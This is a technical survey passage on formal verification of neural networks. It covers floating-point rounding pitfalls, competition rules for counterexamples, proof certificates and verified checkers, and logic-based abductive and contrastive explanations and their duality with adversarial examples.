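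CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that do not exist. PeSCo made a worse kind of mistake when it reported 10 false properties as proved. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the most of any tool that made no mistakes.

Size is the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers with 2 to 10 values, but 3% of those about networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, taken from a reinforcement-learning benchmark in VNN-COMP. No tool solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities. α,β-CROWN, which works with real numbers, can handle VGG16, a far larger network.

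The C standard does not specify exactly how mathematical functions such as the exponential should round, so their results depend on the library. Many verifiers also have no model of these functions. Supplying the code of one library, MUSL, removed nearly all the wrong answers that CBMC and Pinaka gave on the 180 problems that use them. But it also gave the tools more code to analyse, and several then solved fewer problems.

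On this benchmark, the 2025 version of ESBMC answered 231 problems correctly and 10 incorrectly. The 2026 version gave no incorrect answers but solved only 114.

### Counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Rounding also affects "refuted" answers, because a counterexample can work in one program and fail in another. NeuroCodeBench translated VNN-COMP problems into C and re-ran the known counterexamples for 208 refuted properties. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version.

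Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. On the small network at radius 0.99995, the lowest margin is 0.00005, so the property holds. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would also allow the input (0, 1.00005), where the margin is −0.00005. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

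The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a reference program, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on a CPU. If the outputs meet the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "proved" is penalised for a wrong answer. If the outputs miss the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool that submitted it still gets full points, but it cannot count against a tool that answered "proved".

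Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Rounding can make a mathematically valid counterexample fail narrowly in the reference program, and they did not want to penalise tools for that. But the reference program is only one floating-point implementation, and a borderline input might pass there and fail elsewhere. The rule therefore makes the judgement reproducible, but the judgement still depends on the software. Tools can also earn full points for contradictory answers. On the small network at radius 0.99995, the input (0, 0.99995) misses the condition m ≤ 0 by only 0.00005, so the judges would accept both "refuted" and "proved".

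The rule checks a "proved" answer only if some tool submits a counterexample. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. All five competed in 2026.

### Do these failures need contrived networks?

In Murray's second experiment, no certificate for an ordinary test image failed on a naturally trained network at standard radii. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed by a wide margin. This supports the view that the problem is limited to contrived networks, but the search could have missed counterexamples, and the method it tested had a lot of slack. Jia and Rinard refuted proofs for naturally trained networks, though only at images they had darkened to lie almost exactly on the borderline.

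Borderline cases occur in normal use. For example, a binary search for the largest provable radius stops where almost no slack remains. Murray cites Jin and colleagues, who showed that rounding can push a computed radius above its true value and found adversarial examples between the two. The false certificates had radii thousands of times larger in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit arithmetic, though still well below the standard radii.

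The objection that such networks are contrived is weakest when the network comes from an outside supplier. A buyer or regulator demands a proof to guard against a careless or dishonest supplier, and a dishonest one can build such a network on purpose. The altered MNIST network kept its accuracy and almost all its certificates.

A real-number proof with a comfortable margin is good evidence about the program if the network comes from a trusted team and runs in 32 bits. Rounding errors of a millionth are too small to matter when the lower bound is 0.2, but not when it is 0.0000001. Even a large bound does not protect against a hostile supplier, because Murray's alteration made the rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving the real-number margins nearly unchanged.

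## Proving a verifier's answers right

Verifiers are large programs with bugs, which can cause wrong answers just as rounding can. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, reports that current verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, consists of code that its developers generated over two months with Claude Code, an AI system. It does not appear on the list of incorrect results, but the judges could catch a false "proved" only if another tool found a counterexample.

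A "refuted" answer comes with a counterexample. To back up "proved" answers, some researchers make the verifier write a proof certificate for each one, which a separate and much simpler program then checks. Others prove once that the verifier's method, or its code, can never give a false "proved".

With certificates, nobody has to trust the verifier, because if a bug leads to a false "proved", the certificate should fail the check. However, each answer takes extra time and storage. Proving the verifier itself correct avoids this overhead, but it is practical only for fairly simple programs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider it close to infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou.

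### How SAT solvers prove their answers

Developers of SAT solvers faced the same problem earlier. When no assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, a modern solver records the clauses it learned during its search, and a checker confirms that each one follows from the clauses before it.

For example, no values of p and q satisfy all four of these clauses:

- p or q
- p or not q
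- not p or q
- not p or not q

One learned clause, "p", is enough for a proof. The checker tests it by assuming that p is false. The first clause then forces q to be true and the second forces it to be false, so p must be true. With p true, the last two clauses force q to be both true and false, so the list has no solution. The checker reaches this result by following forced values, without guessing.

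DRAT is the most common format for such proofs. A later format, LRAT, also records which earlier clauses each step uses. This makes checking so simple that researchers have proved LRAT checkers correct. The main track of the annual SAT competition requires a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer.

These proofs involve only true and false values, so rounding cannot affect them. A proof about a neural network also involves sums of real numbers.

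### Farkas' lemma

Farkas' lemma guarantees that, for any list of linear constraints, either some point satisfies them all or there are multipliers that combine them into an obvious contradiction, but not both.

Take the constraints x ≥ 2, y ≥ x and y ≤ 1. Written with zero on the right, they are

x − 2 ≥ 0, y − x ≥ 0, and 1 − y ≥ 0.

With a multiplier of 1 for each constraint, the sum is −1 ≥ 0, which is false. Any point that satisfied all three constraints would also satisfy their sum, so the constraints have no solution. The argument works for any multipliers that are zero or positive, and equations can have negative multipliers too.

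The multipliers are a certificate. A linear programming solver may need a lot of computation to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

A ReLU is not linear, so a network may need more than one set of multipliers. Each case that branch and bound leaves undivided (a leaf of the case tree) needs its own set.

### Certificates for the small network

In the small network, m = 1 + 2a1 − a2, where a1 = ReLU(x1) and a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). The table gives multipliers that rule out a counterexample at radii 0.6 and 0.8. The proof at 0.6 needs no split, and the proof at 0.8 needs one, on the sign of x1 + x2.

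| Constraint on a counterexample | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | ε = 0.8, x1 + x2 < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 − 2a1 + a2 ≥ 0 (the margin is not positive) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a1 − x1 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper limit on a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ε − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.1 ≥ 0 | −0.2 ≥ 0 | −1 ≥ 0 |

The upper limit on a2 differs between the columns. At radius 0.6, it is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.6 − a2 ≥ 0. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs its input unchanged, so the limit is x1 + x2 − a2 ≥ 0. Where x1 + x2 < 0, the ReLU outputs zero, so the limit is −a2 ≥ 0.

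The multipliers come from the slopes that α-CROWN finds. At radius 0.6 the best slope is 0.25, which gives the lower line a1 ≥ 0.25·x1. This line is 0.75 times the constraint a1 ≥ 0 plus 0.25 times the constraint a1 ≥ x1. Since a1 has weight 2 in the margin, the multipliers are twice as large, 1.5 and 0.5. At radius 0.8 the slopes in the two leaves are 0.5 and 0, so the multipliers are 1 and 1 in the first leaf and 2 and 0 in the second. The sums are the negatives of the verifier's lower bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

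To check the certificate for radius 0.8, a program has to:

1. confirm that the two leaves cover both signs of the same ReLU's input;
2. rebuild the constraints for each leaf from the network, the box of inputs and the sign;
3. confirm that no multiplier is negative;
4. add everything up and confirm that the variables cancel and the constant is negative.

At radius 0.6 there is only one leaf, but the checker also has to recompute the range of x1 + x2, which is −1.2 to 1.2, because the upper side of the triangle depends on that range. The checker does not need to search for slopes or choose which neuron to split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

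If a buggy verifier returned "proved" at radius 1.2, it could not produce a valid certificate. The counterexample (0, 1.2) satisfies every constraint in the leaf where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so no multipliers make the sum negative there. The multipliers from radius 0.8, for instance, give 0.2 ≥ 0, which is not a contradiction. If the verifier left this leaf out, the certificate would fail the check that the leaves cover both signs.

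The multipliers can be slightly inexact. If a verifier stored the slope at radius 0.6 as 0.2501, the x1 terms would leave a remainder of −0.0002·x1. The remainder is at most 0.00012 in the box, so the sum is still below −0.099. A checker that uses exact arithmetic and allows for such remainders can therefore accept multipliers from a verifier that rounds.

### Proof production in Marabou

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates of this kind for neural networks and added them to Marabou. Marabou represents a network as a list of equations, with a lower and an upper bound on every variable. Its certificates store one multiplier per equation for each leaf, and the checker works out which bounds to apply.

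In the leaf of the small network where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the multipliers combine the equations into

m = 1 + a1 + (a1 − x1) − x2.

Both a1 and a1 − x1 are never negative, and x2 is at most 0.8. Therefore m is at least 0.2, which contradicts the upper bound m ≤ 0. Marabou has a separate variable for each difference between a ReLU's output and its input, so a split can set either this difference or the ReLU's output to zero by changing only bounds, leaving the equations the same.

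Marabou uses the simplex algorithm, which already forms an equation like this one when it finds that a case is impossible, so recording the multipliers adds little work. On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues measured an average overhead of 5.7%. Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

Certificates can also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou deduced during the search. At radius 0.8, as in the Planet example, a counterexample needs a2 ≥ 1. When a ReLU's output is positive, it equals the input, so x1 + x2 is at least 1 and the certificate needs only one leaf instead of two. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls the starting fact, a2 ≥ 1, a "ground bound" and the bound derived from it, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, a "learned bound". Multipliers can prove the ground bound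 because it depends only on linear constraints. The step to the learned bound depends on the shape of the ReLU, so the checker needs an extra rule for it.

The main weakness of these certificates is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. For example, fifty copies of the small network, with only 100 ReLUs in total, needed 27,201 cases at radius 0.8 without lemmas. With about 200 equations, the certificate would contain more than five million multipliers.

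Both 2025 papers aim to reduce this overhead. For example, a certificate may include lemmas that no contradiction uses, and these can be removed without invalidating the proof. The abstraction approach proves the property on a smaller, simplified network. The certificate must then also show that the simplified network covers everything the original can do, because otherwise the proof would not apply to the original.

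Proof production also has limited coverage. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a proof mode that works with only some of the tool's features. Desmartin and colleagues add that Marabou does not produce proofs for the approximations it uses on curved activation functions.

### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved it correct. A bug or rounding error in the checker could make it accept a false certificate.

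Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they could run the checker and prove it correct without translating the code between two languages. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, no values satisfy the equations, the bounds and the ReLU constraints together. At each leaf of the tree, a valid set of multipliers gives a sum that is always negative, but any solution would make that sum zero or positive, so the leaf has no solution. At each split, any solution of the larger case must satisfy the bounds of at least one of the two smaller cases, so if no leaf has a solution, neither does the original problem.

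The proof needs only the half of Farkas' lemma which says that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The verifier relies on the other half, that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, because it has to find them. Desmartin and colleagues proved the first half in nearly 200 lines.

The problems used to test the checker came from a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and from robot controllers with 32. Marabou produced 506 certificates. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates smaller than 5 megabytes, which were the only ones they were run on.

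| Average time per problem | Collision avoidance | Robot controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, to verify the property | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker took almost five times as long as the verification, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues think exact arithmetic is one cause. Another is that the code stores data in simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow, so faster data structures might close part of the gap.

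The tests ran without lemmas that depend on the shape of the ReLU. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but the proof of correctness does not cover them yet. This is a serious gap because Marabou relies on them for larger problems. The guarantee also applies only to the equations that Marabou generated, and nobody has proved that these match the network file and the property.

### Certificates for other branch-and-bound verifiers

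Marabou's certificates suit a verifier based on the simplex algorithm, but most of the fastest verifiers compute bounds in other ways. Duong and colleagues designed a certificate format for branch-and-bound verifiers in general and added it to NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

Their certificates contain no multipliers, only the signs that define each leaf. For the small network at radius 0.8, the main part would be:

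```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_2 0))))
```

Here N_2 is the input of the second ReLU, x1 + x2. For each leaf, the checker builds a mixed-integer program with these signs and uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to determine whether any input can violate the property. It accepts the certificate if Gurobi rules this out for every leaf.

Verifiers can support this easily because they only have to record their splits, and it keeps the certificate small. But the checker has more to do, because a ReLU whose sign the leaf does not specify remains a choice between 0 and 1, and Gurobi may have to search through those choices. If a certificate had one leaf and no signs, the checker would be solving the whole verification problem itself.

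Duong and colleagues tested the format on 400 problems from 16 networks, with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. They checked proofs from NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, and the checker accepted 93.7% of one verifier's proofs and 99.4% of the other's. α,β-CROWN's proofs averaged 230 leaves and NeuralSAT's averaged 95, but NeuralSAT's leaves were harder for the solver. On 54 problems that Marabou had verified, the longest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

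The checker has only about 800 lines of Python. Its developers tested the core with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, though only to a limited depth. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* also assumes in its correctness argument that the solver gives right answers, and suggests using several solvers as a safeguard.

That assumption matters because Gurobi is a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Very large weights that cancel each other, as in the attack on MIPVerify, might cause errors in this checker too. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN also use Gurobi for some of their work, so a single Gurobi bug could produce a false answer and then cause the checker to accept it. Marabou's multipliers avoid this problem because they can be checked without a solver.

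### Proving the bounding rules

A bound-propagation verifier uses only a few rules, such as the upper side of the triangle for an undecided ReLU, so developers can prove the method correct by proving that every rule is sound. The bounds are then valid for any network. Developers normally write these proofs by hand, which takes considerable expertise. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that automates the proofs.

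A developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver to check whether any neuron values could satisfy a rule's input bounds but violate its output bounds. If no such values exist, the rule is sound.

Suppose a developer mistypes the upper side of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l), as u·z/(u − l). For the small network, the mistyped rule gives a2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. With slope 0.25, the lower bound on the margin becomes 1 − ε/2, which is 0.4 at radius 1.2. The verifier would therefore return "proved" even though (0, 1.2) is a counterexample. An SMT solver can expose the mistake by finding values such as l = −1.2, u = 1.2 and z = 1.2, for which the ReLU outputs 1.2 but the mistyped rule gives an upper bound of 0.6.

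A rule is hard to prove right because it has to work in every possible network. A neuron can have any number of inputs, and its bounds may refer to neurons in distant layers. ProveSound checks the rule on a "symbolic" network that represents every part of any network to which the rule could apply, so the result holds for any number of layers. Singh and colleagues report proofs for layers with millions of parameters. Their main example is DeepPoly, a verifier that substitutes linear bounds backwards through the network much as CROWN does.

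The proof covers the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, not the program that people run. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA, on which α,β-CROWN is built, are too large and complex to verify in the same way. If the mistyped formula appeared only in the library, ProveSound would not find it. The proof also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, and it does not show that branch and bound covers every case.

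### A robustness certifier with verified code

In a 2025 CAV paper, Tobler and colleagues proved the code of a robustness certifier correct. The certifier, the Lipschitz-based one from the rounding experiments, compares an input's margin with L·ε.

That comparison is simple, so most of the work goes into computing the constant L. L depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If the program underestimates this norm, L may be too small and the certifier unsound. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the norm from below. As Murray explains, Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above.

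A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other unchanged has a spectral norm of 3. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is √10, or about 3.16. For any matrix, this value is at least as large as the spectral norm. Gram iteration multiplies the matrix by its transpose, which squares the two factors to 9 and 1. The same calculation then gives about 9.055, whose square root is 3.009. Another round gives 3.00006. The program can stop after any round because each result is an upper bound on the norm.

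The certifier's exact fractions get roughly twice as long with each multiplication, and Murray found the method far too slow for large networks.

One proof covers every answer this certifier gives, so it doesn't need to store certificates. The guarantee still applies only to the network as computed with exact real numbers.

Murray's own certifier has a different gap, because Murray ran a Python program that nobody has proved correct. A proof in the proof assistant Rocq covers the method but not this separate implementation. The proof accounts for rounding in the network and assumes only some standard facts about spectral norms. Neither project provides verified code for a network that runs in floating point.

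Murray also used AI tools to develop the Rocq proofs. Rocq checks every step, so it would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. But Rocq cannot detect a theorem that states the wrong thing, so Murray reviewed the definitions, the assumptions and the main statements.

### What people still have to trust

Even with a valid certificate and a formally verified checker, a claim that a deployed network is robust depends on several other things:

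- **The network file.** The Imandra checker works from equations that Marabou wrote. If Marabou misread the small network's minus sign as a plus, the margin would never fall below 1, and it could produce a valid certificate at any radius. The checker of Duong and colleagues reads the network file itself, but its file reader could also have a bug.
- **The property.** If someone enters a radius of 0.6 instead of 1.2, the certificate will be valid for the wrong question. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect their checker to Vehicle, so that the proof starts from the requirement an engineer wrote.
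- **The arithmetic.** Exact arithmetic in the checker does nothing about rounding in the deployed network, so Murray's altered networks would still get valid certificates.
- **The checker.** A formally verified checker still relies on the proof assistant, the compiler and the computer. Other checkers also rely on unverified code and, in some cases, an outside solver.

These risks matter more for a formal explainer, which may combine hundreds of "proved" answers into one explanation.

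### GPU-based verifiers and the competition

In principle, the GPU-based verifiers that lead VNN-COMP already compute everything a certificate needs. Their slopes translate into multipliers, as in the table for the small network, and the β values in β-CROWN are multipliers for the split conditions. The hard part is recording and checking these multipliers at scale.

Each bound depends on the ranges of the undecided neurons, so a complete certificate has to prove those ranges too. In α-CROWN, the calculation for each range can have its own slopes for all the earlier neurons. A network with 13,600 undecided neurons could therefore need around 90 million slopes per case for the lower limits alone. GPU-based verifiers process hundreds of cases at once and gain much of their speed by keeping little in memory, so writing out all these slopes would slow them down.

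Rounding can also make an exact checker reject a certificate even if the property is true. A verifier that works in 32 bits may compute a bound just above zero when the exact value is just below it. Each additional technique, such as cutting planes or a new bound for softmax, needs its own rule in the checker.

Duong and colleagues avoid storing the slopes by having the checker solve each leaf again. But the checker must then solve the mixed-integer programs that GPU methods were meant to replace, which becomes slow on large networks. The largest network in their tests had 3,920 neurons, while VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs.

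Ladner and colleagues list proofs for all "proved" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition, and cite the growing research on generating them. If the 2026 competition had required them, α,β-CROWN would have needed 1,982 proofs in the main track. At least 123 would have been for vision transformers, which neither Marabou's proof mode nor Duong and colleagues' checker can handle.

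## Abductive and contrastive explanations, and their tie to adversarial examples

A formal explainer uses a verifier to prove two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation shows why the model predicted a class by identifying features whose values are enough to guarantee it. A contrastive explanation identifies features that could be changed, with the others held fixed, to produce a different class.

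### The two definitions

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x1) and can offer either a guarantor (x2) or collateral (x3). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model approves exactly when

x1 and (x2 or x3)

is true. One applicant has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the model approves the loan.

Write κ(x) for the class that the model gives to an input x, v for the input that needs explaining, and c for its class. A set X of features is a weak abductive explanation if

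for all x, if x_i = v_i for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features whose fixed values guarantee the model's prediction is an abductive explanation (AXp) if the guarantee fails when any one of those features is also allowed to change.

For this applicant, {1, 2} is an AXp. The model approves a loan for anyone with a steady income and a guarantor, with or without collateral. Income alone is not enough, because the model refuses (1, 0, 0), nor is a guarantor alone, because it refuses (0, 1, 1). The other AXp is {1, 3}. The full set {1, 2, 3} is only a weak AXp, since removing either feature 2 or feature 3 leaves a set that still guarantees approval.

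A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

there is an x with x_i = v_i for every i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak CXp that stops being one if any feature is removed. The applicant's CXps are {1} and {2, 3}. Losing the income would lead to a refusal, as would losing both the guarantor and the collateral, but losing only one of those two would not.

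A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one, since {2, 3} is a CXp although {1} has fewer features. Adding features to a weak explanation always leaves a weak explanation. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that it is therefore enough to try removing each feature in turn, without testing every subset.

CXps are useful to people who want a different decision. An applicant with only collateral, (0, 0, 1), is refused. The refusal has one CXp, {1}, so a steady income would change the result. The CXp lists only the features to change, and the counterexample that the verifier finds gives their new values.

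The definition of a CXp covers a change to any other class. If someone wants to know why the model chose class c rather than a specific class d, the condition becomes κ(x) = d. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller distinguishes this kind of question from one that compares two cases, such as "why did she get a loan when I did not?". A CXp concerns a single input, so it does not directly answer the second kind.

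The definitions also extend to models that output a quantity. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, replaces "the same class" with "an output that differs by at most δ", where the user chooses δ.

### Each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element would leave it with no element from some set. The applicant's CXps are {1} and {2, 3}, so a hitting set must contain 1 and either 2 or 3. The minimal ones are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are exactly the AXps. Conversely, a hitting set of the AXps must contain either 1, which is in both, or 2 and 3 together, so the minimal ones are {1} and {2, 3}, which are the CXps.

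This holds for every classifier. The formula for a weak AXp is the negation of the formula for a weak CXp on the remaining features. Fixing X therefore guarantees the class exactly when the features outside X do not form a weak CXp, which means that they contain no whole CXp. So X is a weak AXp exactly when it includes at least one feature from every CXp, and the minimal sets of this kind are the AXps. Swapping AXps and CXps in this argument proves the other direction.

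*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) derived this duality from a theorem about diagnosing faulty equipment that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s. When a circuit gives a wrong output, a conflict is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the output, so it must include something from every conflict. For a classifier, a feature counts as "working" if it keeps its value, and the equivalent of the wrong output is a class other than the one predicted. The conflicts are then the AXps and the diagnoses are the CXps.

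Because of duality, a feature appears in some AXp exactly when it appears in some CXp. If a feature is a CXp on its own, as income is in the loan example, every AXp must contain it, as *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) notes. Given all the explanations of one kind, a program can compute all those of the other kind without running the model again.

### Adding a distance

Both definitions let the free features take any value, whereas an adversarial example must lie within distance ε of the original input. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore add the distance to each formula. A set X is a weak distance-restricted AXp if

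for all x, if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and x_i = v_i for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set Y is a weak distance-restricted CXp if

there is an x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, x_i = v_i for every i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The proof of duality carries over unchanged. The original definitions are a special case where the norm is ℓ0, which counts changed features, and ε is the total number of features.

Their example is a classifier with three real-valued features. It returns class 1 if

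0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3,

and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), which has class 1. Without a distance limit, changing any one feature can change the class. For example, x3 = 4 makes x2 + x3 equal to 5, which is more than 4·x1. Each feature is therefore a CXp on its own, and the only AXp is {1, 2, 3}.

Now suppose that x must stay within ℓ1 distance 1, so the changes to the three features add up to at most 1. If x1 stays at 1, then x2 + x3 is at most 3, which is below 4, and the class cannot change. Setting x1 to 0 or 2 does change it. So {1} is the only AXp and also the only CXp. Repeating the calculation for other distances gives:

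| ℓ1 distance ε | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | the empty set | none |
| Above 0.5 and up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| Above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |

Changing the input by a distance of up to 0.5 never changes the class, so the guarantee holds with no features fixed. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) confirms that duality covers this case. There are no contrastive explanations to hit, so the empty set is trivially a minimal hitting set.

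A weak CXp remains one as the distance grows, because the larger distance still includes all the earlier inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva also claim that the number of AXps never falls as the distance grows, but one of their examples contradicts this. The input is (1, 1), both features lie between 0 and 1, and the class differs from that of the input at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If it differs nowhere else, then at ℓ∞ distance 0.5 the only CXp is {1, 2}, so there are two AXps, {1} and {2}. At distance 1, the CXps are {1} and {2}, so the only AXp is {1, 2}.

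### The correspondence with adversarial examples

If x is an adversarial example, the features in which it differs from v form a weak CXp, because x is the input that the definition requires. Conversely, a weak CXp at distance ε means there is an adversarial example within ε that changes only features in that set. A model is therefore robust at radius ε exactly when no CXp exists at that radius, and the empty set is then its only AXp.

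The network from the earlier sections, m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2), is robust at (0, 0) with ℓ∞ radius 0.8, so it has no CXp there. At radius 1.2, the adversarial example (0, 1.2) changes only x2, so {2} is a CXp. The input (0.05, 1.2) is also adversarial, with a margin of −0.15, but it changes both features and gives only the weak CXp {1, 2}. Attacks on images usually have the same drawback. PGD typically changes almost every pixel, so the resulting weak CXp includes nearly the whole image and explains little until a program removes the superfluous features.

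The AXp at radius 1.2 is also {2}. With x2 fixed at 0, the margin is 1 + ReLU(x1), which is at least 1. In general, an AXp is a minimal set of features that, when fixed, rules out every adversarial example. If x1 and x2 were sensor readings, an engineer could secure this prediction by protecting the second sensor from tampering. A CXp is a minimal set of features that an attacker would have to control to change the prediction.

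To check the AXp, a verifier needs only the usual robustness query with one feature fixed:

−1.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.2, x2 = 0, and m(x1, x2) ≤ 0.

The answer "unsat" proves that {2} is a weak AXp. If the answer were "sat", the free feature x1 would form a weak CXp. An explainer can therefore use any verifier that accepts fixed features.

Research on counterfactual explanations reached a similar connection by another route. A counterfactual explanation is a complete altered input x′ with the desired output y. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), both a counterfactual and an adversarial example can come from minimising

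d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

where f is the model, d measures the change to the input, d′ measures how far the output is from y, and λ sets the balance between them. This optimisation finds one altered input, whereas a CXp also comes with a proof that no smaller part of its feature set would do.

### The earlier result without a reference input

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a different duality. Their "absolute" explanation is not tied to a particular input v; it is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees class c for every input that has them. Their "counterexample" is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some class other than c, which makes it stronger than the single input that a verifier returns.

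For the loan model, the absolute explanations of approval are "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1". The counterexamples are "x1 = 0" and "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0". Every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two classes.

These counterexamples involve the same features as the applicant's CXps, but the two don't always match. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1, and the input is (1, 0). A CXp keeps the other features at their original values, and changing x1 to 0 then changes the class, so {1} is a CXp. A counterexample in the 2019 sense has to work whatever values the other features take, so "x1 = 0" is not one, because the input (0, 1) still has class 1.

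The group illustrated its theorem with networks trained to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary. For a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample, which makes all 20 pixels white. Any one black pixel in the patch is enough to keep the image classified as a 5, so an attacker has to whiten all 20 to change the result.

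This duality does not involve distance, which the 2019 method uses only afterwards, to pick the counterexample closest to a given input. The method then copies the unspecified features from that input to build an adversarial example. Huang and Marques-Silva note that the duality does not readily apply to AXps and CXps of a particular input. Their own definitions include the input and the radius, and therefore correspond directly to the robustness queries that verifiers answer.

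### Explanations can be too long to read

If a model returns the majority answer among 101 yes-or-no features, and all 101 are "yes", every AXp contains 51 features, far more than a person can keep in mind. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls size arguably the most visible drawback of AXps.

The proposed remedy is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. A probabilistic AXp is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the probability of the original class above a threshold δ. In the majority model, fixing 16 features is enough to exceed 95% if the other features are random and independent. In the loan example, fixing income alone gives a 75% probability of approval.

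Like a conformal guarantee, the shorter explanation gives little protection against an attacker. On the small network at radius 1.2, more than 99% of random inputs keep class A, so the probabilistic AXp at a 99% threshold is the empty set. Yet changing x2 alone can flip the prediction. The probabilities also depend on an assumed input distribution.

These sets are also hard to compute. For logic circuits, the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines search with counting and is believed to be much harder than NP. Removing features one at a time may not lead to a minimal set, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Izza and colleagues found practical methods for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, but not for neural networks. In most of the cases they tested, removing features one at a time did produce a minimal set.

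Formal explanations can be shorter than the alternatives. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey describes a decision tree for tic-tac-toe in which one prediction follows a path of five tests. Using the path as the explanation would list five features, but the only abductive explanation (AXp) contains two of them.

### The free features can take impossible values

An AXp must hold for all values of the free features, which for a photograph include random noise. It may therefore contain features needed only to rule out inputs that never occur.

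One reply is to constrain the inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva define adversarial examples that must also satisfy a condition C(x). Suppose the bank only considers applicants with a guarantor or collateral. The input (1, 0, 0) is then impossible, and {1} becomes the only AXp. This works well when someone can write down the constraint, but nobody has a formula for realistic photographs. A constraint that wrongly excludes real inputs also makes the guarantee unreliable.

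A distance limit is easier to state, since every image within a small enough radius looks like the original. But it often gives an empty explanation. The attack-trained CIFAR-10 network from the Background section withstands attacks on about 75% of test images at radius 8/255. If it really is robust on those images, the only AXp for each of them is the empty set, which does not show what the network responded to. A larger radius gives a more informative explanation, but it brings back unrealistic inputs and makes verification harder. Huang and Marques-Silva leave the choice of the radius ε to the user.

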